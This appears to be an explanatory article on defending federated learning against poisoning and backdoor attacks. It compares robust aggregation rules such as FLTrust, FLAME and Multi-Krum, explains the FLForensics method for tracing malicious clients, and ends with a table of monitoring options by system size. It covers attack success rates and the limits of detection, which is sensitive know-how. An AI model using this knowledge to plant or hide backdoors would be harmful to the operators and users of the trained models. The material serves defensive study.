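Researchers usually test a new defence against attacks they have chosen themselves. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs, clients with similar and with different data, and two training methods, one of which has clients train for longer before each report. There were 2,040 combinations in total. Each simulated system had 20 or 50 clients, all of which took part in every round.

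The table shows averages for some of the defences. The accuracy columns cover eight attacks that alter updates. The other two columns show the success rate of seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, so lower is better. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs.

| Server's rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
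|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Divide and Conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

No rule did best at everything. FLTrust, which relies on trusted data at the server, kept accuracy highest, but nearly half of the targeted attacks on photographs succeeded against it. Multi-Krum defended best against those attacks, but on digits it did worse than plain averaging against altered updates. FLAME was the most consistent. Clipping improved accuracy but barely affected the targeted attacks.

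Most defences did worse when clients had different data. Only FLTrust kept average accuracy at about 80% against altered updates in that setting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data. In another test, on digits, they raised the share of attackers among 50 clients from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by only about 1% with FLTrust and Divide and Conquer, but by about 35% with Krum.

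A defense's average performance can hide cases where it fails almost completely. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* also tested FLAME, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. One backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time on digits, but another succeeded 96% of the time on photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long each method took to run on digits. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and FoolsGold took about 1,600 times as long. DeepSight, which analyses each client's model in detail and tests it on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long. Norm clipping was among the fast methods.

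The benchmark is most useful for networks of organisations, where one compromised member can make up a large share of every round. It doesn't test malicious client shares of 0.01% or 0.1%, where Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping protected accuracy as well as rules that need more computation. The two studies are compatible because clipping limits how much each malicious update can change the model, and the benchmark's attackers could combine many updates.

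### Tracing an attack afterwards

Once someone discovers a backdoor, the operator may want to know which clients planted it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents FLForensics, a method for identifying them from one input that the finished model gets wrong because of the attack. The method requires the server to save the shared model and every client's update during training, by default in every tenth round.

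For each saved update, FLForensics calculates how strongly it pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

score(i) = −(sum over saved rounds of η · ∇L(w(t)) · uᵢ(t))

Here L is the model's error if the attacker's chosen answer counts as correct, ∇L measures how L changes with each parameter, and uᵢ(t) is the client's update, scaled to length 1. An update that reduces L makes the attacker's answer more likely and raises the score. For example, if ∇L is (−1, 0) and η = 1, the update (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.6 to the score, while (0, 1) adds nothing.

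An honest client can also get a high score. If the backdoor makes the model classify certain dogs as trucks, a client with many photos of real trucks also pushes the model towards predicting "truck" in general. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score for a random image labelled "truck". The honest client scores highly on both, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the first. The method separates attackers from honest clients by grouping clients according to their two scores.

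In tests with 40 or 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly across five datasets and three attacks. In one of the harder cases, retraining without the clients it flagged reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. FLForensics can't trace untargeted attacks. When malicious clients attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, it missed 35% of them, though their backdoor worked only 20% of the time. No test had fewer than 10% of clients malicious.

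False alarms are a problem here too, because someone first has to recognise that a mistake comes from an attack. In a test with 50 mistakes caused by a backdoor and 50 ordinary ones, a version of FLForensics correctly identified 96% of the backdoor mistakes and 98% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if users reported ten backdoor mistakes and 100,000 ordinary ones, the method would find nine or ten of the backdoor mistakes but also wrongly attribute 2,000 ordinary ones to a backdoor.

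The saved records took 3 to 22 gigabytes in the experiments. For a model with 1.4 million parameters trained like Google's Japanese one, saving every tenth round would take about 11 terabytes. But each phone contributed only 2.3 updates on average, so about four fifths of the phones would probably leave no record. The operator would also need a lasting identifier for each phone to connect it to its updates.

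Google designed its 2019 system to avoid keeping these records, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from collecting them. The FLForensics paper acknowledges that someone who broke into the server after training could steal the saved updates, which might reveal clients' data.

The operator could do the same calculation without individual updates by replacing uᵢ(t) with the change in the shared model, w(t+1) − w(t). The result would show which rounds pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which could help the operator choose how far to roll back. This needs only the 17 gigabytes of saved models. It wouldn't identify the attackers, and a backdoor planted in tiny steps might not stand out in any round.

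### What is practical at each size

The table applies to organisations that know each other by name and phones that take part anonymously. A system of 1,000 clients could resemble either group, so its monitoring options depend on how often clients report and whether they accept lasting identifiers.

| Measure | About 10 organisations | About 1,000 clients | 1 million or more phones |
|---|---|---|---|
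| Clipping | Easy, but one member may still have a tenth of the weight | Easy if the server sees updates | Practical, with proofs or protected hardware if updates are hidden |
| Comparing updates | Only 45 pairs, but few honest members to compare | About 500,000 pairs if all report, practical for small models | Possible within a round for small models, if the design allows access |
| Following clients over time | Practical | Practical if they report often | Rarely practical |
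| Response to an alarm | Investigate the member | Drop the update, and investigate repeated alarms | Drop or down-weight the update for that round |
| Health statistics | Members can check their own logs | Automatic alerts | Automatic alerts by region and phone model |
| Testing the combined model | Every member tests it | A random group votes | Random groups test it, then a staged release |
| Clipping plus noise | Usually costs too much accuracy | Depends on the size of each round | Works best with thousands of clients per round |
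| Rollback | Easy | Easy | Easy on the server, slower to reach every phone |
| Tracing | To a member, if all agree to keep updates | To a client, with about 150 gigabytes of records | At best to a round |
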